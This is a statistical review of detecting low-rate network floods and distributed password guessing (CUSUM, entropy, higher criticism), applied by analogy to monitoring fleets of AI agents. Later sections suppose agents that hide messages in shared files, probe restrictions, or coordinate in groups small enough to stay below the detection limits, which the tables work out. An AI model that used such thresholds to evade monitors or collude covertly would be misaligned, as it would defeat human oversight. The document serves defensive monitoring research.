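*Detection of Low-Rate Attacks in Computer Networks* (Thatte, Mitra and Heidemann, 2008) presents a detector that needs only the total number of packets in each millisecond. It doesn't sort packets by sender, which makes it practical for encrypted traffic and busy routers. Within a fraction of a second, it detected artificial attacks that made up as little as 3.5% of the traffic. However, because it only counts packets, it also treated any marked rise in legitimate traffic, such as a sudden rush of visitors, as an attack.

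The same researchers addressed this in *Parametric Methods for Anomaly Detection in Aggregate Traffic* (2010) by adding a second measurement, the entropy of packet sizes. If *q*ⱼ is the share of packets with size *j*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *q*ⱼ log *q*ⱼ

The entropy of packet sizes is zero when all packets have the same size and grows as the sizes become more varied. Suppose a link carries 100 packets, 20 of them at the maximum size. If the number of packets of every size doubles during a busy hour, each size's share stays the same, and so does the entropy. An attack that adds 33 packets of maximum size raises their share from 20% to about 40% and changes the entropy.

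For each measurement, the detector runs a sequential probability ratio test. Like CUSUM, this test accumulates likelihood ratios, but it has two thresholds. The result is "attack" if the accumulated ratio reaches the upper threshold and "no attack" if it reaches the lower one, and the test then restarts. For a false-alarm probability *α* and a probability *β* of missing an attack, the upper threshold is (1 − *β*)/*α*. Thatte and colleagues set *α* to one in 100 million, so the data must be about 100 million times as likely with an attack as without one. They needed such a small *α* partly because it applies to each run of the test, and the test restarts constantly. The detector raises an alarm only if the tests for both measurements reach their upper thresholds within a tenth of a second of each other.

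On a recording of a real attack, the older detector raised two false alarms and took 280 milliseconds to find the attack. The new one raised none and took 336 milliseconds, so the extra measurement added only 56 milliseconds. The researchers also sent 67 attacks across the internet from Colorado to Los Angeles, at 20 to 40 Mb/s, and the detector found them all within seconds. It raised no false alarms in 24 five-minute recordings without attacks, one for each hour of a day, but these total only two hours of traffic.

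The detector generally missed attacks below 2% of the background bit rate because it estimated their size as zero, though it did find one real attack at 1.2%. It also requires two measurements to agree, so it can miss attacks that show up in only one. Thatte and colleagues generated attacks with packet sizes that imitated normal traffic, at a volume equal to 30% of the background. Detection took 0.77 seconds when the sizes matched 58% of normal traffic and 1.5 seconds when they matched 71%. At 78%, the detector never raised an alarm, although the packet count alone had crossed its threshold almost immediately.

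### Finding pulses by their rhythm

Timed pulses, like those of the shrew attack, are harder to find by counting packets. In one of Chen and Hwang's examples, the attacker sends a 70-millisecond burst once a second and is silent 93% of the time. Every ten-second count includes ten bursts and looks like slightly heavier steady traffic. The victims also slow down, which removes legitimate packets from the count and can cancel out the increase.

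The rhythm of the bursts can still be seen if the operator counts packets every millisecond. The method multiplies each count by the count a fixed delay later, averages the products, and repeats this for different delays. With one burst a second, the average is high for delays of one, two or three seconds, because bursts then line up. A Fourier transform turns these averages into a power spectrum, which gives the amount of variation, or energy, at each frequency. Bursts once a second put energy at multiples of 1 cycle per second (hertz). For bursts of 70 milliseconds, this energy fades out near 14 hertz (1 divided by 0.07 seconds). Normal traffic has more of its energy at higher frequencies. In Chen and Hwang's simulations, a typical stream containing an attack had over 90% of its energy below 20 hertz, compared with 60% for a normal stream.

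When routers pooled their alerts, the method detected up to 95% of attacks with 10% false alarms. If the 10% is the share of attack-free streams that trigger an alarm, a router that checked one such stream a minute would raise about 144 false alarms a day.

Spectral methods can be slower than packet counting at detecting a steady flood. In 2008, Thatte and colleagues compared their packet-counting detector with a spectral one, which took three times as long to find a 7 Mb/s attack and eight times as long to find a 30 Mb/s attack. The attacks ran at a constant rate, so their only periodic signal came from the even spacing of the packets, which other traffic may easily disturb.

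### Combining three measurements

Legitimate traffic can have a regular rhythm too, and a purely spectral detector may mistake it for an attack. Kang, Yang and Zhang (2015), in *Accurately Identifying New QoS Violation Driven by High-Distributed Low-Rate Denial of Service*, tried to solve this by combining three measurements:

- a weighted sum of the control flags in each packet's header, because attack tools often fill the headers of forged packets with random values;
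- the spectrum of the average packet size in a router's queue, because pulses of very short packets make the average drop at regular intervals;
- the gap between requests and responses, divided by the usual number of responses, which is essentially the quantity that Wang and colleagues used.

A *hidden Markov model* describes each measurement. It assumes that the network moves between states that nobody can observe directly, and that each state makes some measurements more likely than others. Let *O*ᵢ be the sequence of values for measurement *i*, and *Q*ᵢ the most likely sequence of hidden states behind it. The combined probability from the viewpoint of measurement *i* is

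*p*ᵢ = *p*(*O*ᵢ) × ∏ *p*(*O*ⱼ | *Q*ᵢ), with the product taken over the other two measurements *j*

and the final score is a weighted sum of the three. The formula treats the other two measurements as independent once the hidden states are known. Kang and colleagues concede that this is always false in practice, but it keeps the number of parameters small. The detector cuts the traffic into segments, marks those with a very low probability as questionable, and raises an alarm when the share of questionable segments is too high.

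The researchers launched attacks from some of 60 virtual computers and merged the attack traffic with traffic from CERNET, China's academic network. They compared their detector with a spectral method and a non-parametric CUSUM that tracks traffic volume. The table gives the results for the hardest of five test groups, which had 300 attacks, heavy traffic and legitimate flows with a regular rhythm. The last column is an average over 100 datasets with different conditions.

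| Detector | Alarms | Attacks found, of 300 | Share of alarms that were false | Average detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM on volume | 768 | 178 | 77% | 48.14% |
| Spectral | 588 | 250 | 57% | 69.39% |
| Three measurements combined | 323 | 279 | 14% | 92.78% |

The paper's abstract reports improvements of 23.39% over the spectral method and 44.64% over CUSUM, which are percentage-point differences between average detection rates. In relative terms, the combined detector found about 34% more attacks than the spectral method and 93% more than CUSUM. The paper uses "false-positive rate" to mean the share of alarms that were false, not the share of normal periods that triggered an alarm. In a group with rhythmic legitimate traffic and no attacks, the combined detector raised no alarms, compared with 18 for the spectral method and 45 for CUSUM.

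These results are weak evidence about CUSUM as a test, because Kang and colleagues changed both the measurements and the statistical method. A CUSUM on the gap between requests and responses might have done far better than one on volume. The spectral analysis is also inconsistent. Kang and colleagues give a sampling interval of 0.1 seconds, which can't reveal any frequency above 5 hertz, but they report that 98.65% of the attack's energy lies below 51.5 hertz and plot frequencies up to 150 hertz. The actual sampling rate or the units must differ from those stated.

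### Real attacks and unfamiliar networks

Researchers generate their own attacks because recordings of real low-rate attacks are scarce, and because they then know exactly when the attack began and can vary its strength. But such a test mainly measures how well a detector finds the attack patterns that the test's designers already had in mind. If the attack tool sends very short packets with random flags, a detector that looks for these will do well, but the test does not measure how well it would detect an attacker who sends ordinary packets.

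Recorded traffic also doesn't react to the attack. The victims of a real pulsed attack slow down and try again later, which changes the background traffic. Even a steady attack changes on its way through the network. Thatte and colleagues found in 2010 that attacks sent over the internet took longer to detect than those merged into a recording by software. They suspect that other traffic distorted the attacks at each of the eight to ten routers on the way. In their 2008 paper, a real attack that made up about a quarter of the traffic took roughly ten times as long to detect as a similar artificial one. The delay was still well under a second, so the finding matters less for this detector than for the many others that have only been tested artificially.

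Recent studies have tested whether machine-learning detectors work on networks other than the ones they were built for, though on botnets and web floods in general instead of low-rate attacks specifically. The studies report an F1 score, which combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect detector. *BRIDGE and TCH-Net* (2026) presents a detector for botnets of internet-connected devices that scored 0.83 when its training data included all five of the study's data sets. When the researchers held one data set out of training and tested on it, the average score fell to 0.56. A detector that flagged everything would score 0.67 if half of the records were attacks. The researchers conclude that using the detector on a new network would require further training on local traffic or changes to the detector.

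*Tanchun* (2026) reports a more encouraging result on a narrower question. The study injected five real web floods into traffic from a university's web servers, trained its detector on one flood at a time and tested it on the others. Most scores were close to or above 0.90. All the background traffic came from that university, so the results don't show whether the detector would work on other networks.

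A detector may transfer poorly because it has learned accidental features of a data set. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) cites earlier work in which classifiers reached high accuracy on a popular benchmark using only the destination port, the number that identifies the service a packet is meant for. High scores can also mean that a benchmark is too easy. The survey *Detecting and Mitigating DDoS Attacks with AI* (2025) reports that even classic machine-learning methods get near-perfect results on most available data sets, which suggests that the data lack the complexity of real traffic.

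A CUSUM has only a few settings, so it is less likely to be fitted to such accidents. Wang and colleagues used the same settings at UNC and Auckland and had no false alarms at either. This is some evidence that the settings transfer between networks, although both were university networks and the recordings were short.

### Choosing what to measure

The choice of measurement can matter as much as the choice of test. If one quantity responds as strongly to the attack as another but normally fluctuates half as much, each observation of it carries about four times as much information, and the detection delay falls to about a quarter. CUSUM is already close to optimal when its assumptions hold, so refining the test could not shorten the delay as much. The gap between SYNs and replies is a good choice because TCP's rules link the two at any hour of the day, while the number of SYNs alone has no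 fixed level.

A result from Siris and Papagalou seems to contradict this. On a recording from the University of Crete, their CUSUM on plain SYN counts outperformed Wang and colleagues' method of comparing SYNs with FINs. But they ran that method with an alarm threshold of 9 and an allowance between 1 and 10, whereas Wang and colleagues set both to 1 for incoming traffic. If the normal gap between SYNs and FINs was close to zero, as in Wang and colleagues' recordings, then even with an allowance of 1 the method would miss any flood that added less than 100% to the normal rate. Either these settings put the method at a disadvantage, or the gap in Crete was naturally much larger. If it was larger, the gap was stable on one network but not on another, and an operator has to check its stability locally.

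The same reasoning applies to AI agents. Suppose the agents in the example fleet save files to shared storage, from 10,000 an hour at night to 20,000 during the day. If some agents secretly exchanged messages through 500 extra files an hour, those files would not stand out in the total. But if each assigned task normally produces two files, the hourly ratio of files to tasks might have a standard deviation of only 0.015. With 10,000 tasks an hour, the extra files would raise the ratio from 2 to 2.05, more than three standard deviations. The ratio is useful only if it stays steady when the work changes, and no protocol requires an agent to save two files per task the way TCP requires a server to answer a SYN.

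## Can a site's totals reveal attackers who each look like ordinary users?

One failed login means little, because everyone mistypes a password now and then. But at a site with many users, the share of logins that fail stays fairly steady, and a large group of password guessers raises it even if each makes only a few guesses. *Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing* (Javed and Paxson, 2013) presents a detector built on this idea and applies it to eight years of logins at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US research centre. The detector first looks for a rise in the site's total failures, then works out which computers caused it.

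Attackers still guess passwords this way. Microsoft's *Chinese threat actor Storm-0940 uses credentials from password spray attacks* (2024) describes a network of hijacked routers that tried each account only once a day in about 80% of cases. *No (Bad) CAP*, from the security company Huntress, reports a "low-and-slow" campaign in July 2026 that rotated through roughly 12,800 addresses.

The laboratory's records cover 2005 to 2012 and include 2,243 servers and 4,364 users. Javed and Paxson first removed the easy cases, computers that failed to log in to one server at least 20 times within an hour and never succeeded. Legitimate users rarely fail more than ten times before they get in. Removing these computers left about 500 password logins a day.

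### Counting failures in batches

The detector counts the failures in every 100 consecutive login attempts across the whole site. Javed and Paxson chose batches of equal size rather than equal periods because failure rates can mislead when a period has few attempts. A 50% failure rate could easily be chance if it comes from four attempts in a quiet hour, but not if it comes from 50 attempts. Batches also fill faster when an attacker speeds up, which shortens the delay before detection.

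A normal batch averages 7 failures, with a standard deviation of 4.24. Javed and Paxson designed the detector to find a rise of 10 failures per batch and, following the usual rule, set the allowance to half of that. The resulting CUSUM subtracts 12 from each batch's failures (the mean of 7 plus the allowance of 5) and raises an alarm when the sum passes 20. If five batches contain 16, 18, 14, 19 and 17 failures, the sum goes from 0 to 4, 10, 12, 19 and 24, and the detector raises an alarm at the fifth batch.

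To choose the threshold, Javed and Paxson used the probability of each failure count to calculate how the sum moves from one whole number to another. The table gives their results for four thresholds. The third column converts the average run length into time, at the laboratory's rate of five batches a day.

| Threshold | Batches between false alarms | Time between false alarms | Batches to detect a rise of 10 |
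|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 144 | 29 days | 3 |
| 20 | 3,720 | 2 years | 5 |
| 30 | 99,548 | 55 years | 7 |
| 40 | 2,643,440 | 1,450 years | 9 |

Each increase of 10 in the threshold makes false alarms about 27 times rarer and adds only two batches to the delay. This is the logarithmic trade-off that Lorden proved, here with a realistic distribution instead of a bell curve.

### Why failures vary more than coin tosses

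If every attempt failed independently with a probability of 7%, the number of failures per batch would follow a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 100 tosses of a biased coin. Its standard deviation would be √(100 × 0.07 × 0.93), or 2.55. The actual standard deviation is 4.24, so the variance is 2.8 times the binomial variance. Statisticians call this *over-dispersion*.

Javed and Paxson give two reasons for it. Some users fail more often than others, and one user's attempts affect each other. Someone who has forgotten a password will probably fail again, while someone who mistyped it will probably succeed on the next try.

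A *beta-binomial* distribution allows for this by letting the failure probability vary from batch to batch. At the laboratory that probability averages 7%, with a standard deviation of about 3.4 percentage points. For batches of *n* attempts with an average failure probability *p*, the variance is

*np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

where *ρ* is the correlation between two attempts in the same batch. The laboratory's figures imply a correlation of only about 0.018, but with 99 other attempts in the batch that is enough to nearly triple the variance.

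The choice of distribution greatly affects the predicted rate of false alarms. The same detector would run for more than a million years between false alarms with a binomial distribution, but about two years with the beta-binomial.

Javed and Paxson tested this prediction on eight years of data from which they had removed suspected attackers and automated logins. The model predicts one false alarm per 3,720 batches, which at five batches a day is one every two years, or about four in total. The detector raised 12. If the model were right, the chance of 12 or more would be less than one in a thousand. The result seemed to fit the model because Javed and Paxson had mistakenly converted the rate to two false alarms a year, and so expected 16.

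One possible explanation is that the calculation treats batches as independent, although a user with a forgotten password can cause failures in several consecutive batches. The failure rate also varied from year to year, and the mean and standard deviation come from the first four years only. A false alarm every eight months is still tolerable, but an operator should measure the false-alarm rate on real data even when a model fits well.

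Attack-free data was hard to obtain. Javed and Paxson call the problem circular, because removing slow guessers from the records requires a way to recognise them. As an approximation, they removed every computer that never logged in successfully and a few others that failed almost every time.

### From an alarm to a list of attackers

When the failures in a batch of 100 attempts rise from 7 to 17, the operator can estimate how many attempts were guesses. If guesses almost always fail and honest users still fail 7% of the time, about 11 of the attempts were guesses, and about six of the other 89 were honest failures. More than a third of the failures therefore come from honest users, so the operator can't block every computer that failed without blocking honest users too.

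Herley and Schechter (2019), in *Distinguishing Attacks from Legitimate Authentication Traffic at Scale*, use similar assumptions to estimate the share of attack traffic at large websites, and explain why this share matters for judging a single login. Suppose that 95% of malicious attempts, but only 0.5% of honest ones, fail with one of the 100 most common passwords. If half of all attempts are malicious, such a failure is almost certainly an attack. If one attempt in 10,000 is malicious, the probability is below 2%. An alarm on the total shows that attacks are common at that moment, which makes the evidence against each computer easier to interpret.

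Javed and Paxson's second stage first marks out the attack period, which runs from five batches before the alarm, to allow for the detection delay, until a normal batch appears. It then leaves out the computer with the most failures and checks whether the alarm would still have gone off. In about three-quarters of cases it would not, which meant a single computer was responsible, and Javed and Paxson set those cases aside.

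The detector next uses past logins to clear honest users. It clears a pair of computer and username if that computer has already logged in successfully under that username, since its user has no need to guess the password. It also clears a computer that fails with a username one character away from one it has used successfully, since this is probably a typing error. On days with an attack, the first rule cleared about 100 pairs on average, and the second cleared fewer than two. Neither rule protects against an attacker who has stolen a password, which Javed and Paxson leave out of scope.

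The remaining computers might be attackers working together, attackers working alone, or honest users with no history. To separate them, Javed and Paxson looked for "coordination glue", meaning that many computers tried the same servers or the same usernames. They drew a network linking each computer to its targets and searched for groups with many links inside and few outside. Computers in very small groups were probably honest users or lone attackers. When the targets showed no clear pattern, Javed and Paxson also considered timing, the number of attempts per computer and whether usernames ran in alphabetical order.

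They did this grouping by hand, which was manageable because there were few alarms. They also argue that some reliance on rules of thumb is almost unavoidable. If a method could confidently identify each participant from its own behaviour, the operator could run it on every computer from the start and would not need to monitor the total.

### What eight years of logins contained

The first stage reported 99 attack periods, of which nine were false alarms. Javed and Paxson grouped the other 90 into 35 campaigns involving 9,306 computers. In 62 of the 90 periods the attackers shared a set of target servers, in 25 they shared the username "root", and in three they had no common target. The longest attack lasted about a month and a half. Two campaigns succeeded in breaking in, and the laboratory apparently never noticed one of them, a 2007 attack.

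Javed and Paxson counted only 37 harmless computers that the second stage wrongly classified as attackers. The true number may be higher, because they treated any accused computer that never logged in successfully, then or later, as a confirmed attacker. This would include the computer of a legitimate user who failed to log in and gave up. Javed and Paxson also had no complete list of attacks, so nobody knows how many the detector missed.

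A monitor on each server would have missed all 35 campaigns, because the attacking computers averaged only about two attempts per server per hour. But the operator could have caught most of them by totaling each computer's attempts across all servers. In one campaign, two computers tried more than 53,000 of the laboratory's addresses, each making over 20,000 attempts an hour. Javed and Paxson name only three campaigns that required the site-wide failure count, and their table marks a fourth as stealthy. In one of the three, 1,734 computers each made fewer than six attempts an hour, against only five servers. Much of the benefit therefore came from pooling the servers' records, and even a simple threshold on each source could have used those pooled records.

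As a design target, Javed and Paxson accept that an attacker can make about 45 guesses a day, or nine in each of five batches, without being detected. A persistent attacker would have to guess more slowly, because nine extra failures per batch exceed the allowance of 5. At that rate, the sum would rise by about 4 per batch and reach the threshold in little more than a day. At about 25 guesses a day, the sum would no longer drift upward, but random variation would still set off an alarm after about a week. The figure of 45 is more realistic for an attacker who guesses for one day and then stops.

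An attacker who knows valid usernames could break into an account roughly every six weeks with only 45 guesses a day. Herley and Schechter cite studies of leaked passwords in which a list of about 100 common passwords matched roughly 5% of accounts. At that rate, each break-in takes about 2,000 guesses.

### Automating the search for participants

Later researchers still struggled with attribution. In *Araña*, Islam, Bohuk and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 34 million login requests at two universities. They combined each address's requests over a day, filtered out those that looked harmless, and used an algorithm to group the rest by similarity. People then examined the groups. This revealed 29 clusters of attacks, some spread over hundreds of addresses. An earlier search for addresses with very many requests had found only three attacks. Islam and colleagues also had no reliable labels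 showing which requests were malicious.

When attackers reuse the same material, a site can detect them automatically by their shared targets. Singh, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Where The Wild Things Are*, studied four years of SSH logins on about 500 servers at CloudLab, a computing service for researchers. Every legitimate username had at least one failed login, and honest users overlapped with attackers on measures such as the number of attempts per address. But many attackers used the same lists of usernames, including one list of 16 names that was used from 31,249 addresses.

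Singh and colleagues built a blocker that bans an address as soon as it fails to log in with a listed username. In simulations on ten weeks of later data, it stopped 99.5% of attacks and wrongly blocked 40 addresses. Fail2ban, a common tool that counts failures per address, stopped 66.1% with its default settings and wrongly blocked 217. When Fail2ban was also set to ban addresses after one failure, it stopped 85.2% but wrongly blocked 1,051.

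The blocker ignores usernames that are valid at the site, to avoid locking out real users. So it would have missed one of the stealthiest campaigns at Berkeley, in which 88 computers tried six usernames, all valid there. A list of known attack material works against attackers who try the same thing at every site, but a site's own total can also reveal an attacker who has prepared for that site in particular.

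### Possible counterparts among AI agents

Javed (2016), in *Detecting Credential Compromise in Enterprise Networks*, suggests using the two-stage design for other security problems where detectors currently apply a threshold to each source. Monitoring AI agents is one such problem, but the mapping below is an analogy, not a finding from the study.

| At the laboratory | Possible counterpart in a fleet of agents |
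|---|---|
| Failed login | A request that the system refuses, such as opening a forbidden file or contacting a blocked address |
| Batch of 100 login attempts | A fixed number of consecutive requests from the whole fleet |
| Past successful login | Earlier approved use of the same resource by the same account or project |
| Shared servers or usernames | Several agents trying to reach the same file, server or software package |

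Refused requests are like failed logins. Ordinary agents cause some, but agents searching for a way around a restriction should cause more. Counting failed logins works against password guessing because nobody can guess passwords without failing often. But counting refusals would not detect agents that copy a model by asking it ordinary questions, because the system would answer them all.

Batches would fill much faster in a large fleet. If each agent in the example fleet made one request an hour that the system could refuse, the fleet would fill 100 batches of 100 requests every hour. With the laboratory's failure pattern and threshold, detection would take about three minutes, but there would be a false alarm every 37 hours. Raising the threshold from 20 to 40 would cut false alarms to one every three years and add less than three minutes to the delay.

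The operator would also have to measure over-dispersion at the batch size in use, because a slight correlation matters more in larger batches, as it does in the example fleet's total. The laboratory's human users may also be a poor guide to the size of the correlation among agents. Javed and Paxson had to remove long-running scripts from their data because a correctly configured script almost never fails, while a misconfigured one fails repeatedly. Agents are automated too, and one that keeps retrying a forbidden request could behave much like a misconfigured script.

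History is less useful if the operator starts a new agent for every task, which is why the table refers to accounts and projects. An operator who relies on history could also clear the wrong agents, because an agent that misuses a resource it already has permission to use would look as innocent as an attacker with a stolen password.

Shared targets are also weaker evidence among agents. Honest users at the laboratory had little reason to fail on the same set of servers, but agents assigned to the same project may all request the same forbidden file because their instructions mention it. The operator would need to compare the targets with the assigned tasks before treating them as a sign of coordination. Someone would also have to investigate each alarm. The laboratory had 99 attack periods in eight years, about one a month, and a busy fleet could produce that many much faster.

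## How few agents can take part before their effect is lost in the total?

Counting failed logins at Berkeley exposed password guessers because they made a noticeable share of the site's login attempts. A smaller group is harder to find this way because the total also varies randomly with the activity of people who aren't part of the attack.

### The break-even point

Suppose that *k* of *N* independent agents each score *d* standard deviations higher than normal. The sum of all the scores then rises by *kd*. The standard deviation of the sum is √*N*, so the rise, measured in standard deviations of the total, is

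*kd* / √*N*

The table applies this to the example fleet, where √*N* is 100, assuming each participating agent scores 0.1 higher. The delays are for a CUSUM on the hourly total, tuned to the actual size of the rise and set to give one false alarm per 10,000 hours.

| Agents taking part | Rise in the total, in standard deviations | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 1 hour |
| 1,000 | 1 | 15 hours |
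| 100 | 0.1 | 600 hours |
| 10 | 0.01 | 5,600 hours |

If all 10,000 agents take part, the operator can use the total to detect within an hour a change that would take 600 hours to find in one agent's scores. With 100 participants, monitoring the total is no faster than monitoring one agent, because together they shift the total by 0.1 standard deviations, the same amount that each shifts its own score. The break-even point is therefore √*N* participants. With only 10, the detection delay is more than half the average time between false alarms, so an alarm would be weak evidence of a real change.

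A similar threshold applies when an analyst searches a complete record afterwards. *High-dimensional sparsity-adaptive multiple change-point detection* (2026) cites a 2021 proof by Liu and colleagues that the limits of detection follow different rules for small and large groups. The rules change when the number of affected streams is of the order of √(*N* ln ln 8*n*), where *N* is the total number of streams and *n* is the length of the record. For 10,000 agents and 10,000 hours, that expression is about 156.

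The scores of the uninvolved agents hide the effect in the total. If the operator knew which 100 agents were taking part and added up only their scores, the sum would rise by 10, or one standard deviation, and detection would take 15 hours instead of 600. Statisticians have looked for ways to achieve some of this reduction without knowing which agents are involved.

### Following each agent separately

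The simplest alternative to a total is to watch every agent and raise an alarm on the most suspicious one. For each agent and each possible starting time, the operator adds up the scores since then and divides by the square root of the number of hours to get *U*. For a normal agent, *U* follows the standard bell curve whatever the starting time, so the operator can compare short and long periods. For a participant, the mean of *U* grows as *d*√*n* over *n* hours. The alarm goes off when the largest *U* in the fleet reaches a threshold.

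If a monitor scores each agent separately and watches only the highest score, uninvolved agents can't dilute the signal. The threshold does have to be higher with 10,000 agents, because any of them could cross it by chance. But this rule makes little use of extra participants. They speed up detection only because, with more of them, one is likely to reach the threshold sooner by chance. Xie and Siegmund (2013), in *Sequential Multi-Sensor Change-Point Detection*, simulated 100 streams in which the affected ones rose by one standard deviation, with the threshold set to give a false alarm every 5,000 steps on average. Watching the largest stream detected the change in 25.5 steps when one stream was affected and 7.2 when all 100 were, although in the second case the plain total would have risen by ten of its own standard deviations in the first step.

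Yajun Mei proposed running a CUSUM on every stream and adding up the results. Because a CUSUM never falls below zero, an innocent agent's low scores can't cancel a participant's high ones. In Xie and Siegmund's simulations, detection took 3 steps when all 100 streams changed, but 53.2 when only one did. Innocent agents still add noise to the sum, because a CUSUM designed for a rise of 1 averages a little over 0.5 when nothing is wrong, so 10,000 of them add up to more than 5,000 at any moment. Chan (2015) had to set the alarm threshold for this sum at 5,640 in the simulations for *Optimal Sequential Detection in Multi-Stream Data*.

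Another approach is to search for the group of agents that best fits an attack. Tartakovsky and Spivak count 2^*N* − 1 possible groups, which for 10,000 agents is a number with more than 3,000 digits. Chen, Adibi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mixture-of-Experts Framework for Multi-Stream Quickest Change Detection*, say the search therefore takes too much computation. If the streams are independent and the size of the rise is known, the operator can avoid the search. For any given starting time, the best group consists of every stream whose evidence is positive, so the operator can add up the positive values. But many normal streams have slightly positive evidence by chance, and the best group includes them all. Xie and Siegmund tested this rule, and it needed 82 steps to find a change in a single stream, longer than any other method they tried.

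### Discounting agents that look normal

Xie and Siegmund's own method gives little weight to weak evidence. The operator assumes that some fraction *p*₀ of the agents takes part, and each agent then contributes

ln(1 − *p*₀ + *p*₀ exp(*U*²/2))

with any negative *U* counted as zero. The operator adds the contributions of all agents for each possible starting time, and raises an alarm when the largest of these totals reaches a threshold. This is a *mixture* procedure, because the formula mixes the possibility that the agent is uninvolved with the possibility that it takes part.

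If *p*₀ is 0.1, an agent with a *U* of 1 adds 0.06 to the total, one with a *U* of 2 adds 0.5, and one with a *U* of 4 adds 5.7. Thousands of unremarkable agents therefore add little noise, while several fairly suspicious ones can together set off the alarm. With this setting and 100 streams, the detection delay was 31.6 steps when one stream changed, 6.7 when ten did and 2 when all did. When ten streams changed, watching the largest stream took 12.6 steps and Mei's sum took 9.6.

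The true fraction can differ considerably from *p*₀ without much harm, and setting *p*₀ somewhat too high seems to do less harm than setting it too low. Xie and Siegmund also ran two versions side by side on 400 streams, with *p*₀ at 0.02 and 0.33, and raised an alarm when either reached its threshold. When one stream rose by 1.5, the pair detected the change in 17.8 steps, compared with 23.3 for a single version with *p*₀ at 0.1 and a similar false-alarm rate. When 160 streams rose by 0.2, the pair took 12.3 steps and the single version took 14.4.

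Chan refines the score by replacing *U*²/2 with *U*²/4 and adjusting a constant, which makes it most sensitive to barely detectable groups. He sets *p*₀ near 1/√*N*, or 0.01 for the example fleet.

### Counting slightly unusual agents

*Higher criticism* starts from a story that the statistician John Tukey told his students in 1976. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague explains that chance alone should produce 12.5. Tukey suggested testing whether the *number* of significant results is surprising. In *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, Donoho and Jin (2004) generalized this by repeating the comparison at many significance levels.

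The operator first converts each agent's score into a p-value, the probability that a normal agent would score at least as high. If *F*(*α*) is the fraction of agents with a p-value of *α* or less, higher criticism is the largest value of

√*N* × (*F*(*α*) − *α*) / √(*α*(1 − *α*))

over a range of levels *α*. Each of these values is the excess of suspicious agents at that level, measured in standard deviations.

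Suppose that 100 agents in the example fleet each score 2 higher than normal in a given hour. The total rises by two standard deviations, which happens by chance about once in 44 hours. No single agent is likely to have a score that is extraordinary for a fleet of this size. But about 29 agents score above 3, when chance alone would produce 13 or 14, and a count that high occurs by chance only about once in 6,000 hours. (The full method needs a somewhat stricter threshold, because it tries many levels.)

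Participants average a score of 2, but they stand out more when the operator counts scores above 3, which gives an excess of 4.3 standard deviations, than when the operator counts scores above 2, which gives 3.2. Donoho and Jin explain that although participants become rare at such high scores, normal agents become rare even faster. Their method tries every cutoff, so the operator doesn't have to guess the right one.

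*Higher-Criticism for Sparse Multi-Stream Change-Point Detection* (Gong, Kipnis and Xie, 2024) adapts the method to continuous monitoring. At each step, the adapted method runs a detector such as CUSUM on every stream, converts the results to p-values, and raises an alarm when higher criticism exceeds a threshold. The streams with p-values at or below the level with the greatest excess form a list of suspects, which helps with attribution but is rough. In the example above, if that level corresponded to a score of 3, the 29 suspects would include 13 or 14 innocent agents and only about 16 of the 100 participants.

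### Comparing the delays

The table gives the average detection delay, in steps, for 10,000 streams when the affected streams rise by one standard deviation and the average run length is about 5,000 steps. The first row uses the same approximation as the earlier CUSUM delays. The rows for the largest stream, Mei's sum and Chan's score come from Chan, and the other two come from Gong and colleagues.

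| Method | 1 stream affected | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM on the plain total | 3,300 | 480 | 14 | 1 | 1 |
| Largest single stream | 32.7 | 18.6 | 13.9 | 11.1 | 9.4 |
| Mei's sum of CUSUMs | 246.5 | 46.7 | 12.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Xie and Siegmund's mixture | 64.5 | 13.9 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Chan's score | 37.7 | 13.3 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Higher criticism | 25.8 | 12.4 | 6.7 | 3.5 | 1.0 |

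At 100 affected streams, the plain total and the largest single stream are equally fast, as the break-even rule predicts, while the mixture and Chan's score are about three times faster. The more elaborate methods gain less when the group is very small. Gong and colleagues found that an alarm on the smallest p-value alone took 12.7 steps to find ten affected streams, hardly more than the 12.4 for higher criticism. Chan's figure for the largest stream is higher, at 18.6, because the two papers measure the evidence in a single stream differently, so small differences between their rows mean little.

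No method in the table is fastest for every group size. Chen and colleagues found the same within one family of detectors. They computed a Shiryaev–Roberts statistic for each of 100 streams, ranked these from largest to smallest, and multiplied each by a weight that increased down the ranking. Steeper weights give the many moderate streams more influence relative to the few extreme ones. When three streams rose by 0.5, detection took 47 steps with the gentlest weights and 108 with the steepest. When all 100 rose, it took 17.6 steps with the gentlest and 7.8 with the steepest. An operator who can't guess the group's size would do better to run several detectors in parallel, as Xie and Siegmund suggested. If only one can be run, either of the mixture scores is a reasonable choice. In simulations with 1,000 streams, *A grid-based methodology for fast online changepoint detection* (2025) found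 that Xie and Siegmund's and Chan's detectors were among the fastest when 1, 10 or 100 streams changed, and the fastest when all of them did.

### The detection boundary

A better method might find smaller groups, but there is a limit no method can beat. Yuri Ingster worked out this limit for a single set of measurements, and Donoho and Jin proved that higher criticism reaches it even when the size of the group and the strength of the signal are unknown.

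Write the number of participants as *k* = *N*^(1−*β*), so that a larger *β* means a smaller group, and the rise in each participant's score as √(2*r* ln *N*). For groups smaller than √*N*, where *β* is between ½ and 1, detection is possible if *r* is greater than

- *β* − ½, when *β* is at most ¾;
- (1 − √(1 − *β*))², when *β* is greater than ¾.

Below this boundary, no test does better than a guess as *N* grows. The second formula is also the boundary for a test that watches only the largest score. In the limit of large *N*, that test is therefore as good as any for groups smaller than about the fourth root of *N*, which is 10 agents in the example fleet. Between 10 and 100 agents, methods that combine evidence have an advantage.

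For the example fleet, 2 ln *N* is 18.4. Ten participants correspond to a *β* of ¾ and a limit of ¼ for *r*, so each participant's score must rise by √(18.4/4), or about 2.1, for detection to be possible. A single participant's score must rise by about 4.3. An agent that scores only 0.1 higher each hour can still reach these levels, because its accumulated evidence over *n* hours grows as 0.1√*n*.

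| Participants | Rise needed in each | Hours to build up at 0.1 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 | 1,840 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 790 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 460 |
| 30 | 1.5 | 240 |

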